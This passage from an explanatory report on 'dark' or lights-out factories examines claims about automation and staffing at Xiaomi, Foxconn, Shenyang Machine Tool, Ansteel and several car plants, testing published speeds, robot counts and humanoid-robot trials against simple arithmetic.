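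### Faults that nobody detects

These calculations assume that a faulty machine stops. Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor at the University of Rhode Island, told The Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop that had run well unattended for a while. The shop then took an order for parts in an expensive alloy. One night a die, the shaped tool that bends the metal, broke while the building was empty, and the machine had no way to alert anyone.

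The staff came in the next morning and found "things all over the floor". Sodhi said, "Their quarterly profit went down the tube in that one night." He did not name the shop or give the loss in dollars.

When a machine stops at a fault, the plant loses the rest of the night's output. If the machine keeps running, the plant also loses material, in proportion to the machine's speed and the time until someone notices. If a tool breaks at midnight and the crew arrives at eight, a machine that makes a part every 20 minutes spoils 24 parts, while a press that makes one part a second spoils 28,800.

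ABA-PGT's president, Samuel Pierson, preferred to find a broken machine in the morning and look for the root cause, because workers on site tend to keep a faulty process going without fixing the cause. This works only if the machine stops before it does much damage.

An alarm can shorten the wait for help. At Hard Milling Solutions, a machine shop in Michigan, a machine emails the owner, Corey Greenwald, when it stops. Michigan Public's *Lights-Out Machining* describes him getting one of these emails on a beach on a Sunday afternoon. He can look at the machine through a camera, diagnose the problem and load a corrected program remotely, but someone still has to go to the shop and press start.

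## China's dark factories in electronics and machine building

A phone is harder to make unattended than a gear or a machined casting because it has many small parts and passes through a long series of stations. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and cars, says it has automated this work at a plant in Changping, a district of Beijing. Some press articles go further and describe the plant as having no workers.

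### Xiaomi's phone plant at Changping

Xiaomi's Changping plant began mass production in July 2024, according to *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (Shi, 2024). The plant cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) and covers 81,000 square metres. It has 11 production lines and a stated capacity of 10 million flagship phones a year.

Claims about how much of the work is automated have become more modest since Xiaomi announced the plant. In February 2020 the company's founder, Lei Jun, said it was building a completely unmanned factory (Zhang, 2020, *Lei Jun*). *Xiaomi plans new intelligent factory to make 10m smartphones annually* (Cheng, 2020) used the same description that October. When the plant opened in February 2024, China's state news agency, Xinhua, citing the district government, reported only that robots did most of the work (*China's Xiaomi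 opens new factory in Beijing*, 2024). In July 2024 Lei said in a video that "100% of the key processes are automated" (New Atlas, *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*). The Malaysian news agency Bernama later visited and reported an automation rate of 81%.

Both percentages can be right. If a line has 100 steps and the company counts 81 of them as key, it can automate every key step and still leave 19 to people. Xiaomi does not define "key process" in its public claims, so the 81% figure is more informative.

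A plant with an 81% rate could still employ many people. If people do 19 steps on each phone and each step takes ten seconds, each phone needs 190 seconds of work, or about 528,000 hours a year for 10 million phones. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, the plant would need 264 people for those steps alone. The real number could be much lower if the steps are quicker or if one person handles a whole tray of phones at once.

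Bernama also reports a yield of 99%, against an industry standard of 98%. If yield means the share of phones that pass, the plant would produce 100,000 failed phones a year at full capacity, or about one every five minutes. It has to repair or scrap them, and finding out why a phone failed is often skilled work.

### Who works at Changping

*Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) follows a phone through the plant, with photographs from Xiaomi. Surface-mount machines first place tiny components on circuit boards. Robot arms then carry up to 40 boards at a time to the test equipment, and another robot reinforces the boards with steel plates and cushioning. In final assembly, machines attach the back cover and check the phone for water resistance and cosmetic flaws. Later tests cover the antenna, camera, display and battery use.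 Sensors monitor the process throughout. For example, if the weather changes how thick the glue is, the software adjusts the pump pressure.

People do two jobs in this account, loading components into the surface-mount machines and moving assembled phones to the packaging equipment. Huy Duc does not say how long the machines can run on one load of components.

Other people watch the plant from a control room that Xiaomi calls the "War Room". TechSpot counted a handful of them in a video that Lei posted. They monitor the company's manufacturing software, which Lei said could "identify and solve issues" by itself. The technology site Notebookcheck visited the plant and described a more limited role for the software. It looks for early signs of equipment faults and sounds an alarm when something deviates from normal. Software can correct a pump's pressure, but in Notebookcheck's account, when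 an alarm sounds, technicians step in immediately to deal with the problem.

A group from Tsinghua University toured the plant in April 2025. Basnet (2025), in *Immersion Day at Xiaomi*, says the students saw automated maintenance that reduced manual oversight, but doesn't explain which maintenance tasks the equipment did. Basnet also thanks a factory director, a second director, two associate directors and several department heads. They may not all work at the plant every day, but a plant with departments has more staff than the few people in the control room video.

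Much of the expertise at Changping is probably Xiaomi's own. The company says it developed all of the factory's software and 96.8% of its equipment. Huy Duc applies the 96.8% to hardware in general, while SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* applies it to packaging equipment. If the broader version is right, Xiaomi has the same advantage as Fanuc. SlashGear says people remain at Changping for supervision and maintenance, which robots cannot yet do.

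None of these accounts gives a headcount for the plant, so it is impossible to calculate how many phones Changping makes per worker or to compare its staffing with that of an ordinary phone factory.

### One phone a second, or one every six

A plant that makes 10 million phones a year without stopping finishes one every 3.15 seconds on average, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. If it runs 90% of the time, it has to finish one every 2.8 seconds while it runs. Popular accounts give other speeds, which imply very different outputs.

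| Stated speed | Phones a year if production never stops |
|---|---|
| One a second | 31.5 million |
| One every 3.15 seconds | 10 million |
| One every six seconds from the whole plant | 5.3 million |
| One every six seconds from each of 11 lines | 57.8 million |

The claim of one phone a second is older than the Changping plant. In November 2019 Lei told a conference about an earlier factory, in the Yizhuang area of Beijing. Gizchina's *Xiaomi 5G factory will produce 60 smartphones per minute* (2019) reports that this factory would make 60 phones a minute, over 60% more than a traditional factory, and gives its capacity as 1 million phones a year. At 60 a minute, it would make 1 million phones in less than 12 days, so that speed cannot have been the factory's average, though it may have described one fast machine or a burst of production. According to Zhang, Xiaomi later explained that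 Yizhuang was a trial plant not meant for mass production.

Writers probably carried the one-phone-a-second figure over to Changping when it replaced Yizhuang as Xiaomi's showpiece. SlashGear attributes the figure to Xiaomi's marketing for the new plant and calls it an exaggeration. It still appears in headlines such as BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People*. ECOticias' *Goodbye to human assembly lines* (2026) has one phone a second and "without a single worker" in its headline, but the article calculates 3.15 seconds per phone.

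The six-second figure cannot be the time it takes to turn a circuit board into a finished phone. The figure comes from Huy Duc, who describes it that way and attributes it to Xiaomi. But Notebookcheck saw a line about 100 metres long that ran from circuit-board testing to final inspection. To cover that distance in six seconds, a phone would have to move at 60 kilometres an hour without stopping for assembly or testing.

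Six seconds makes more sense as the interval between finished phones. A line can finish phones at short intervals even if each one spends a long time on it. At full capacity, each of Changping's 11 lines would finish a phone about every 35 seconds. If a phone took an hour to pass through, about 100 would be on the line at once. An interval of six seconds for the whole plant would mean about 5.3 million phones a year, roughly half its stated capacity. That is a plausible level of production, though Xiaomi has not explained the six-second figure this way.

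Figures for Xiaomi's appliance plant in Wuhan, which followed its car and phone plants, are also inconsistent. China Daily quotes a Xiaomi manager, Shan Lianyu, as saying that the plant can make an air conditioner every 6.5 seconds and has a peak capacity of 7 million a year. At that rate, nonstop production would come to only 4.9 million a year; making 7 million would require one every 4.5 seconds. The larger figure may include equipment that Xiaomi has yet to install. Jiemian's *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build* gives both numbers without explaining the difference, and says the plant uses the same manufacturing software as Changping. The trade site All About Industries says the Wuhan plant needs "very few workers and engineers", but does not give a number.

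### Foxconn and the 60,000 jobs at Kunshan

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for Apple and other brands, announced ambitious automation plans well before Xiaomi. It once set a goal of a million robots, but Adam Toobin wrote in 2016 that it was not believed to be near that number.

In May 2016 the South China Morning Post reported that a Foxconn factory in Kunshan, near Shanghai, had cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000 by introducing robots. The source was Xu Yulian, head of publicity for the Kunshan region. In the BBC's *Foxconn replaces '60,000 factory workers with robots'*, Foxconn confirmed that it was automating many tasks but denied that this meant long-term job losses. The company said it was training employees for work such as process and quality control, and expected to keep a large workforce in China.

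Dan Panzica, a former Foxconn vice president turned industry analyst, doubted that robots were the cause. He told Motherboard that many of the company's operators were temporary workers, often students who worked for a term and then went back to school. Foxconn also moved staff between sites, and Kunshan was an expensive place to employ them. Panzica accepted that Foxconn laid people off when projects ended, but said there was "no way" it would lay off 60,000 operators. He was judging from his experience at the company and had no new figures for Kunshan.

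A fall in demand could also explain much of the drop. People's Daily Online's *Foxconn replaces 60,000 workers with robots* (2016) mentions that Kunshan's factories had once made up to 120 million laptops a year and now made only 51 million. That is a fall of 58%, while Foxconn's workforce there fell by 55%. The peak year for laptops may not match the year of the 110,000 figure, and the Foxconn factory may have made other products. But a factory that lost more than half its orders could cut half its workers without buying any robots. Even so, in 2024 TechSpot still said that machines had replaced the 60,000 workers.

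On 25 May 2016 Foxconn's chairman, Terry Gou, told a summit in Guiyang that one of the company's factories was already operating smoothly without lights. He expected robots to take over 47% of assembly work within a decade. People's Daily Online reports that he also ruled out cutting Foxconn's entire workforce of one million, because maintenance and certain machines still depended on people. The article does not identify the factory or its products.

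*iPhone Manufacturer Foxconn Aims for Full Automation of Chinese Factories* (Morris, 2016) reported that by the end of that year Foxconn had the larger goal of fully automating its Chinese factories. *Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Singh and Azamfar, 2019) stated that Foxconn's Shenzhen plant had automated most of its production lines and was "truly becoming a lights-out factory". The paper gives little evidence for this. It doesn't state how many people worked at the plant or how long it ran unattended, and "most" implies that some lines were not automated.

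Panzica said that during his time at Foxconn, its engineers usually combined several workers' routine jobs into one station with a robotic element, which an operator still loaded and unloaded. This can remove a large share of the jobs on a line without letting it run unattended for long. For example, a station that replaces four workers with one operator cuts labour by 75%, but it stops when the operator goes home.

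### Machine tools at Shenyang

Shenyang Machine Tool, in north-east China, makes metal-cutting machines for other factories and has converted three of its workshops into what it calls dark factories. Xinhua's *探访“黑灯工厂”* (September 2026) describes a 10 p.m. visit to one of them. The People's Daily article on a Chinese dark factory appears to be a Japanese version of this report.

The machining centres are gantry machines, in which a bridge-like frame carries the cutting tool over a large workpiece. Driverless carts bring the workpieces, and mechanical arms grip and clamp them. Xinhua's *老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (November 2026) adds that the carts run on rails and that finished parts go through cleaning, a buffer and inspection. The company also uses a digital copy of the production process to predict and improve the work. It began this conversion programme in 2021.

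Machining large parts suits unattended work better than phone assembly does. A large workpiece usually stays on a machine for much longer than a phone stays at a station, so the carts make fewer deliveries and there are fewer loose parts to jam the machines. A mistake wastes more work, though, because a broken tool can ruin a casting after hours of machining.

According to the November report, a night-shift inspector remains on site, watching screens in a monitoring room at one side of the hall. The screens show machine temperatures, spindle condition, workpiece positions and energy use. The Chinese job title, 巡检员, normally means someone who makes inspection rounds, so the inspector may also walk through the hall. How long a fault lasts depends partly on how often the inspector does so and on whether the inspector can restart a stopped machine or has to call a technician, but Xinhua reports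 neither.

Some of the plant's other technology also suggests that people regularly enter its buildings. Xinhua's September report says that cameras and software monitor important areas for open flames and smoking, and a smoking alarm is useful only where people might smoke. The report also credits smart lighting and energy management with cutting the workshop's monthly energy use by about 15%.

Wang Xianchun, a manager at the workshop, told Xinhua that one person used to look after one or two machines at most and loaded them by hand. He said the automated line had raised production efficiency by 50%, but he did not define efficiency. If he meant output per worker, two people now do the work of three, which is useful but far from an empty factory. Fanuc's founder estimated that his 1980 plant needed only a fifth of the usual workforce, a fivefold increase by the same measure. If Wang meant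 output per machine, the gain could come from running through the night, and the figure would be little guide to staffing.

Both Xinhua reports describe the plant as running around the clock, but neither gives its longest run without human help, lists its stops or explains who repairs the machines. Shenyang Machine Tool designs and builds machining centres, including high-precision gantry models that its engineers developed for smart production lines. As at Fanuc, the people who understand the equipment best may therefore work for the company that runs the plant.

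### An ore plant run from two kilometres away

Xinhua's September report also describes a dark factory at Guanbaoshan Mining, a subsidiary of the steelmaker Ansteel. Two ball mills, which are large rotating drums, grind ore in a hall where robots carry out inspections and clean the floor. Operators run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

This plant is more like a 1950s oil refinery than a phone factory. Ore can move through the process as a bulk material, so no machine has to pick up separate parts or position them exactly. Such continuous plants have long had operators in control rooms. Guanbaoshan goes further by using robots for the inspection rounds that a person would otherwise make to look and listen for trouble.

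The operators still run the plant, but from outside the building. They can drive to the mills in a few minutes, so the distance would add little to the time a repair takes. If the control centre were 200 kilometres away, the plant would need mechanics on site or would have to wait for them to arrive. Xinhua does not say whether mechanics are based at the mills or who does the heavy repairs.

### The people who remain

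Most of the evidence about staff comes from the companies and state media. The independent visits to Changping were guided, and Notebookcheck saw a line that Xiaomi had opened for a factory tour. Such visits can show that people are present, but they are weaker evidence that other parts of the plant are empty.

| Plant | Who remains | Where they are | What they do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
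| Xiaomi, Changping | A handful of monitors | Control room | Watch production data | Company video, described by TechSpot |
| Xiaomi, Changping | Technicians | Not stated | Respond to alarms | Independent guided visit by Notebookcheck |
| Xiaomi, Changping | Workers | At the surface-mount machines and near packaging | Load components and move finished phones | Press account by Huy Duc, drawing on Xiaomi |
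| Xiaomi, Wuhan | "Very few" workers and engineers | Not stated | Not stated | Trade press, All About Industries |
| Foxconn, Kunshan, 2016 | 50,000 employees | Across the factory | Not stated | Local official, quoted by BBC |
| Foxconn, stations with robots | Operators | At the stations | Load and unload | Former executive, quoted by Motherboard |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Night-shift inspector | Monitoring room beside the hall | Watches machine data | State media visit by Xinhua |
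| Ansteel, Guanbaoshan | Operators | Control centre 2 km away | Control the whole process | State media visit by Xinhua |

Repair is the largest gap in this record. Only the Changping accounts mention technicians who respond to faults, and those accounts omit how many technicians there are and how often they have to intervene. The companies prefer to publicise production speeds and automation rates.

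### What official counts of smart factories measure

A national programme in China sorts "smart factories" into four grades. Readers can mistake its numbers for a count of dark factories, particularly because Xinhua includes them in its September report on dark factories. The official criteria, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件*, set out what a plant must do to earn each grade.

| Grade | Factories, according to Xinhua | Main requirements for production work |
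|---|---|---|
| Basic | More than 56,000 | Automate key production steps and monitor key equipment in real time |
| Advanced | More than 9,000 | Detect abnormal equipment, control key processes precisely and check key quality features digitally |
| Excellence | More than 500 | Analyse the condition of equipment, diagnose faults and improve processes during production |
| Leading | 15 | Use AI to make production decisions and adjust lines as conditions change |

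No grade requires a factory to run without people for any length of time, so a plant with workers at every line could reach the top grade if its software and equipment were advanced enough. The programme admits only industrial companies above a certain size and also judges their finances, safety record and management systems. A machine shop that runs unstaffed every night could therefore fail to reach even the lowest grade.

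Factories must automate key production steps to qualify for even the basic grade. Xiaomi's claim to have automated 100% of its key processes therefore resembles a standard that more than 56,000 Chinese factories have met in some form. Its Changping factory may be far more automated than most of them, but the claim alone does not show this.

The criteria list 20 performance indicators, including the share of key equipment under numerical control, the reduction in defects, equipment use and energy savings. Another is the improvement in output per employee, which should rise when machines replace workers but can also rise when sales recover. None measures the number of people on the floor, the length of an unattended run or how often someone had to help a machine.

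The programme also requires every applicant to have a group of specialists in smart manufacturing. At the excellence grade, which Shenyang Machine Tool received in 2025, a company must have a fairly complete system for training people to build and run smart factories. At the leading grade, a company must develop experts and offer guidance to other companies.

Robot sales figures do not show how many dark factories China has either, because they count robots that need an operator beside them all day the same as robots that run unattended. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) cites figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, showing that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. Electronics manufacturers bought 96,400 of them, and the metal and machinery industry bought 78,700.

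## Car plants: automated body shops and staffed final assembly

In a car plant, robots do far more of the work at the start of production than at the end. In the shops that cast, stamp, weld and paint the body, a few people look after hundreds of machines. In final assembly, where the painted body gets its wiring, seats, dashboard and wheels, people still do most of the work by hand. The same company runs both stages and draws on the same budget and engineers for them, so the difference in automation comes mainly from the work itself.

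### From casting to paint

At Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, production starts with die casting, in which a press forces molten aluminium alloy into a mould. *Inside Xiaomi's EV Factory* (Nepori, 2024) reports that one casting replaces 72 parts of the rear underbody and about 840 welded joints, so nobody has to automate that welding. A laser scanner then looks for defects, and software examines 28 X-ray images of each casting.

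Stamping turns flat sheets into body panels. BMW Group's *First North American press shop* describes the process at the Spartanburg plant in South Carolina. A crane places the right die in each press, and a robot-like feeder passes the sheet from one press to the next, at up to 18 strokes a minute. A person could not safely feed heavy sheets into a press at that speed. Finished panels go to inspection under lamps that mimic daylight, which suggests that people look for dents by eye.

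Most car plants have more robots in the body shop, where the panels are joined, than anywhere else. Steel and aluminium panels are stiff, fixtures hold them in the same position each time, and every weld has a known location, so a robot can repeat one program on thousands of bodies. The Chinese carmaker Geely uses Siasun welding robots at this stage. But a person may still have to load the parts. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the usual job, in which a worker takes panels from a rack and sets them on a fixture for the welding robots.

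Robots paint more evenly than people, and a paint booth without people has less dust and exposes nobody to fumes. Paint shops in mature markets were more than 90% automated, according to Harbour, Schmidt and Berking, writing for the consultancy Oliver Wyman in 2018. An electric-car plant also has a battery workshop. A battery pack is a rigid box of near-identical cells, so it suits automation for much the same reasons as a car body. Nepori reports that Xiaomi also inspects its packs with a high-precision detection system.

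### Why people remain in final assembly

Sebastian Schmickartz, production chief for a new factory that Volkswagen was planning, says in Assembly Magazine's *VW to Automate 20 to 30 Percent of Production* that final assembly is "still 90 percent manual work", and that even the new factory was meant to automate only 20% to 30%. An executive at the robot software company Symbio told the magazine that final assembly lines were only 5% automated.

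Flexible parts are one reason final assembly is still staffed. A robot gripping a steel bar can calculate where the far end is, but the far end of a bundle of cables hangs somewhere different each time, and the robot has to find it again before plugging it in. *Why robots are focusing on final assembly processes*, by Vilarrasa, Vidal-Ribas and colleagues at ABB, lists cable plugging and wheel assembly among the hardest jobs. ABB sells robots, so its employees have little reason to exaggerate what robots cannot do.

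Many fastenings are also out of sight. To connect a plug behind a dashboard, a worker reaches around other parts, finds the socket by touch and feels the plug click into place. A robot's arm may not fit through the gap. If it does fit, it may block the robot's camera, so the robot has to rely on force sensors. The soldering robot on the Korean motor line left two cables loose even though it had a force sensor and a clear view of its work.

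Small errors also add up as workers fit more parts. If each of ten parts in a row may be half a millimetre out of place, the last could be five millimetres from its planned position. A worker sees the error and adjusts, but a robot that follows fixed coordinates misses the hole where the part should go.

Cars on the same line also differ. Ten yes-or-no options give 1,024 possible cars, and each new model brings more changes. Michigan Public (2019) described workers at an American Volvo plant checking part numbers against a printout attached to each engine. Variety alone doesn't rule out robots, however. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Status quo, trends and challenges* describes a Volkswagen plant in Emden, Germany, where machines join the body to the powertrain. They identify each car and adjust their grip and movements to suit its chassis and battery. These parts are large and stiff,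 so the machines' main task is to identify the car.

Werner Geiger of Agamus Consult warns in the same article that one failure at a fully automated station can affect large parts of the line. If a robot drops a screw, the station may stop until a technician arrives, whereas a worker would pick up another screw.

Some manufacturers try to avoid the difficult jobs by redesigning the car. Connector Supplier's *Automated Vehicle Manufacturing Accelerates with AI* describes a design that divides the wiring by zone. Workers or machines fit the cables into the roof, body and underbody while these are still separate and easy to reach, then connect the zones. Harbour and his co-authors think further large gains will have to come from such new designs and processes, because carmakers have already automated most of what they can with current cars and processes.

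### Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing

Xiaomi launched its first car, the SU7, in March 2024. The company says its Beijing plant finishes a car every 76 seconds and makes 40 an hour, but that pace would give 47 an hour. *A Trip To The Xiaomi EV Factory In Beijing, China* (Kamil, 2025) reports that the company attributes the difference to a short gap between cars. A rate of 40 an hour would require a gap of 14 seconds.

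Counts of the plant's robots also vary. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said it had 600 to 700 in a broadcast reported by Internet Info Agency (2026), and Travel China's *Xiaomi EV Factory* (2026) lists more than 700. A 2025 Nikkei Asia report, republished by the business site KrASIA, gives 1,000. The higher number may include the driverless vehicles that carry parts, or robots for the second factory that Xiaomi was building next door.

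Nepori toured Xiaomi's plant on a visitors' cart and saw few people. Some oversaw large machines, and others pushed side doors off a conveyor. The Nikkei Asia reporter wrote that robots assembled the body frames without human help, but the tour did not include finished cars leaving the line. Kamil also saw rows of robot arms and very few workers. Xiaomi did not let its visitors film, and Carscoops noticed that the company's factory video skips many assembly steps that probably need more people.

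The plant still has 1,000 people working each of its two shifts, according to the Nikkei Asia report. If a car comes off the line every 76 seconds, each car takes about 21 hours of human labour (1,000 × 76 seconds). At 40 cars an hour, each takes 25 hours.

Very little of this labour is in the body shop. motors.mega.mu's *One car every 76 seconds* (2024) reports 20 employees and 381 robots there. If all 20 work on the same shift, they contribute about 25 minutes of labour to each car. Most of the other 980 people on the shift probably work in final assembly. Nepori calls the assembly line "highly automated, thanks to 39 robots", but the body shop has about ten times as many.

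Popular accounts have applied body-shop figures to the whole plant. Renesis (2024), in *Inside Xiaomi Super Factory in China*, says 20 employees supervise all 700 robots. Gadget Pilipinas reports a "total automation rate of 91%", while Nepori gives 91% for the body shop alone. A reader who combined the Renesis and Gadget Pilipinas claims would picture a car factory run by 20 people, but about 100 times that many work on site.

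Other Chinese plants work faster. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai factory hits 4m car output mark* (2025) says Tesla's plant can finish a car about every 30 seconds, and according to ABB's *Global robotics solutions built for automotive excellence*, a GAC plant in Yichang completes a car body every 46 seconds. These speeds don't measure staffing, because a company can double its output by adding a second line and a second crew. Comparing the plants' labour per car with Xiaomi's 21 to 25 hours would require the number of people on each shift.

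### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors tried to automate on this scale 40 years earlier. Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, wanted to catch up with Japanese carmakers by replacing workers with robots. The Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of his programme of new factories and models at $40 billion to $45 billion.

The company's test site was its Vanguard axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, where it planned to run a third shift with no workers. The University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*, which draws on press reports of the time, lists $52 million of equipment and 42 workers over two shifts. That is more than $1.2 million of equipment per worker.

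Much of the plant was still unfinished in the year of the report of 42 workers. Kochan (1988), in *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts*, found that the machining area was fully operational but the assembly area had barely reached commissioning. GM had not yet built the automated kitting system that was to collect the parts for each axle. Vanguard could cut metal automatically, as Fanuc did, but was behind on bringing the parts together and assembling them. The finished plant may have needed more than 42 people to run it.

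In 1985, GM opened a complete car plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, at a cost of $500 million. University of Texas at Austin's *Results*, also based on press reports, describes robots that smashed cars, dismembered each other, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint everywhere. The carts often broke down. The computers monitoring the robots produced more data than workers could read in time to make adjustments. A year after opening, the plant was still at half its capacity.

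The equipment and its integration both failed at Hamtramck, but there is also evidence that management failed. *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* (Christian Science Monitor, 1986) compares GM's newest factories with NUMMI, its joint venture with Toyota in California. NUMMI used relatively little advanced technology and had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country. Two of the new automated plants, one of them in Detroit, were less productive than many older factories run by GM's American competitors and employed substantially more people. NUMMI's car was based on a Toyota, so an easier design may explain part of its lead. Even so, GM could have improved its factories a great deal without more robots.

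Robert Lutz, who was an executive at GM, Ford and Chrysler, thought GM had miscalculated its savings from automation. It removed hourly workers from the line, but then had to buy the machines and hire technicians who cost much more and whose skill was now essential to production. Lutz also argued that a fully automated plant loses flexibility and has to run at full capacity to earn back its cost.

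GM had planned to build its next family cars without a conveyor. Driverless carts would take each body from one independent workstation to another, so a car with a fault could wait for repair without holding up the rest. The idea was sound, but the software and carts were not ready and would have delayed the new models, so in 1986 GM went back to a conventional assembly line. Richard LeFauve, who ran GM's new Saturn division, said, "You can't start it out with a big-bang approach."

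### Tesla in 2018

Tesla made a similar attempt with the Model 3 at its factory in Fremont, California, and fell months behind its target of 5,000 cars a week. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake. He told CBS News that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it did not work.

Musk gave investors a more specific example that May. Tesla had built a robot to lay fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but it struggled to pick up the soft material. Engineers then compared cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and dropped the mats. Tesla had automated the step before checking whether the car needed it. In June the company added a simpler assembly line in a large tent, with more manual work, and by the end of the month it had reached 5,000 Model 3s in a week.

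### Whether full automation is already feasible

Robots and their software have improved since then, and experts in China disagree about how much human work is still necessary. Ni Jun, a mechanical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says in AFP's *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (2025) that full automation is already feasible in many sectors. He credits China's decision to concentrate on industrial uses of AI. AFP's example is Xiaomi's phone factory, where workers load components and technicians respond to alarms.

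Liu Jingyao, a manager at Neolix, which makes small driverless delivery vans, told AFP that many decisions in his factory still need human judgement and skill. He did not say which decisions he meant. AFP saw workers there calibrating cameras and assembling and testing the computers that drive the vans. Neolix might be able to automate some of this work, such as calibration, if it made more vans.

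Ni and Liu could both be right, because Ni is talking about what is technically possible across many industries and Liu about what one factory does now. Zhou Yuxiang, head of the factory software company Black Lake Technologies, expects factories to "always be hybrid" because owners want to make money and satisfy customers, not to have a dark factory for its own sake. He has an interest in that outcome, since his company sells software for factories with workers. But Fanuc's founder, who sold robots, gave much the same reason for keeping some people.

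General Motors' recent purchases fit this hybrid pattern. *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) reports that in 2026 GM installed more than 50 Fanuc collaborative robots at Factory Zero, its electric-vehicle plant in Detroit-Hamtramck. They help attach components to vehicles, and Hoodline's *Robots roll into GM's Factory Zero as laid off Detroit workers boil* (2026) reports that they work in trim and assembly, where robots have been scarce. GM is also testing software that checks every weld on every body, whereas inspectors used to check four parts a shift by hand.

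The robots arrived while many of the plant's workers were laid off. Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* quotes an Ars Technica report that GM laid off 1,200 workers permanently in October 2025 and another 1,300, supposedly temporarily, the following March. GM blames poor sales of electric vehicles, according to Audacy's *GM replaces workers with robots*. The numbers support this explanation, since each robot would have had to replace 26 people to account for the March layoffs alone. But James Cotton, the local union president, is worried about what happens next. He argued that instead of installing robots, GM could have brought back some of the more than 1,000 union members who were still laid off.

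### Humanoid robots on the line

Humanoid robots might take over more of final assembly because they could stand where a worker stands and use the same racks and tools, so the plant would need less rebuilding. Few companies have published measured results from humanoids in car plants. Even if humanoids could do assembly work, they might not be able to repair other machines.

In March 2026 Xiaomi reported that two humanoid robots had worked for three hours at a station that fits self-tapping nuts. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), they fitted the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time and kept up with the 76-second cycle. At that rate, about 14 of the roughly 142 cycles in three hours would have failed. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, called the robots "interns" in an interview quoted in TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026).

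By July the robot's success rate at a nut-loading station had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robot therefore failed about twice as often as the workers. The table gives the average time between failures at each rate, assuming that the robot works without a break and that the July test also had a 76-second cycle.

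| Station | Success rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi robots, March 2026 | 90.2% | 13 minutes |
| Xiaomi robots, July 2026 | 98% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Xiaomi's human workers | 99% | 2 hours 7 minutes |

A robot at this station would need a success rate of about 99.85% to have an even chance of getting through a ten-hour shift without a failure. A person's failures also matter less, because a worker who notices a crooked nut can usually take it out and try again. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not publish the robot's uptime or how independently it worked. Xiaomi also tried its robots on sorting flexible side panels for the centre console, and they succeeded 90% of the time.

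A trial at BMW's Spartanburg plant lasted much longer. Two Figure 02 humanoids from the American company Figure AI loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture in the body shop. Figure AI reports that they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. Each cycle used three parts, so the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, or one every two and a half minutes of running time, compared with a required cycle of 84 seconds. They loaded little more than half the parts that nonstop work at the required pace would have allowed, though they may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line.

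Figure AI set two other targets for each shift: correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a robot could misplace parts four times and still meet the first target, but it would have to correct those mistakes by itself to meet the second. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that the company did not say how well the robots met their targets. The company did identify the forearm, where motors, wiring and electronics share a tight space, as the part that broke most often. For the next model, Figure AI removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

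## Changeovers, new products and improving the line

The humanoid robots at Spartanburg loaded the same welding fixture for 11 months, but many factories switch products every week or even every day. A line that runs well through the night may still need a skilled setter for each of these changeovers, and a team of engineers when the product is new.

### The steps of a changeover

Setters first clear out what remains of the old product, because a part left in a feeder can end up in the wrong product. They swap the tools and fixtures, load the programs for the next product and calibrate the machines so that positions in the program match the real positions of the parts. The line then makes a first piece. Someone measures it, and the setters correct the machines until a piece passes.

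| Step | How machines can do it | What people often still do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the line | Conveyors and robots carry away finished and leftover parts | Check the feeders for strays |
| Swap tools and fixtures | A magazine supplies cutting tools, a pallet brings its own fixture, a robot picks up another hand | Prepare the tools and fixtures |
| Load programs | A central computer sends the program that belongs to the pallet | Write and correct the programs |
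| Calibrate | A camera or probe measures where the part sits | Find the cause when the readings disagree |
| Prove the first piece | A measuring machine checks the dimensions | Judge what the instruments cannot, and decide what to correct |

Setters can do some of this work while the line is still making the old product. They can mount the next fixtures on spare pallets, measure the next cutting tools and test a program in simulation. Industrial engineers call this external setup. Internal setup has to wait until the machine stops, as when a crew changes the die in a press.

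Only internal setup takes time away from production, so factories try to make as much of the setup external as they can. This saves machine time but not necessarily labour. Fanuc's early machining cells could switch parts at night because workers had spent the day clamping parts into fixtures.

Exchangeable hands let one robot do several jobs. In *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), the New York Times reporter John Markoff described them at Tesla's Fremont factory. Robot arms changed hands at a stand between tasks, so one robot could weld, rivet, bond and install a component, while most robots in car plants did only one of these jobs. Tesla also planned to build a second model on the same line, but it would first have to reprogram the robots.

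### Why dark plants make long runs of few products

The share of time a line loses to changeovers depends on the changeover time S, the number of parts in a batch n and the cycle time c:

share of time lost = S / (S + n × c)

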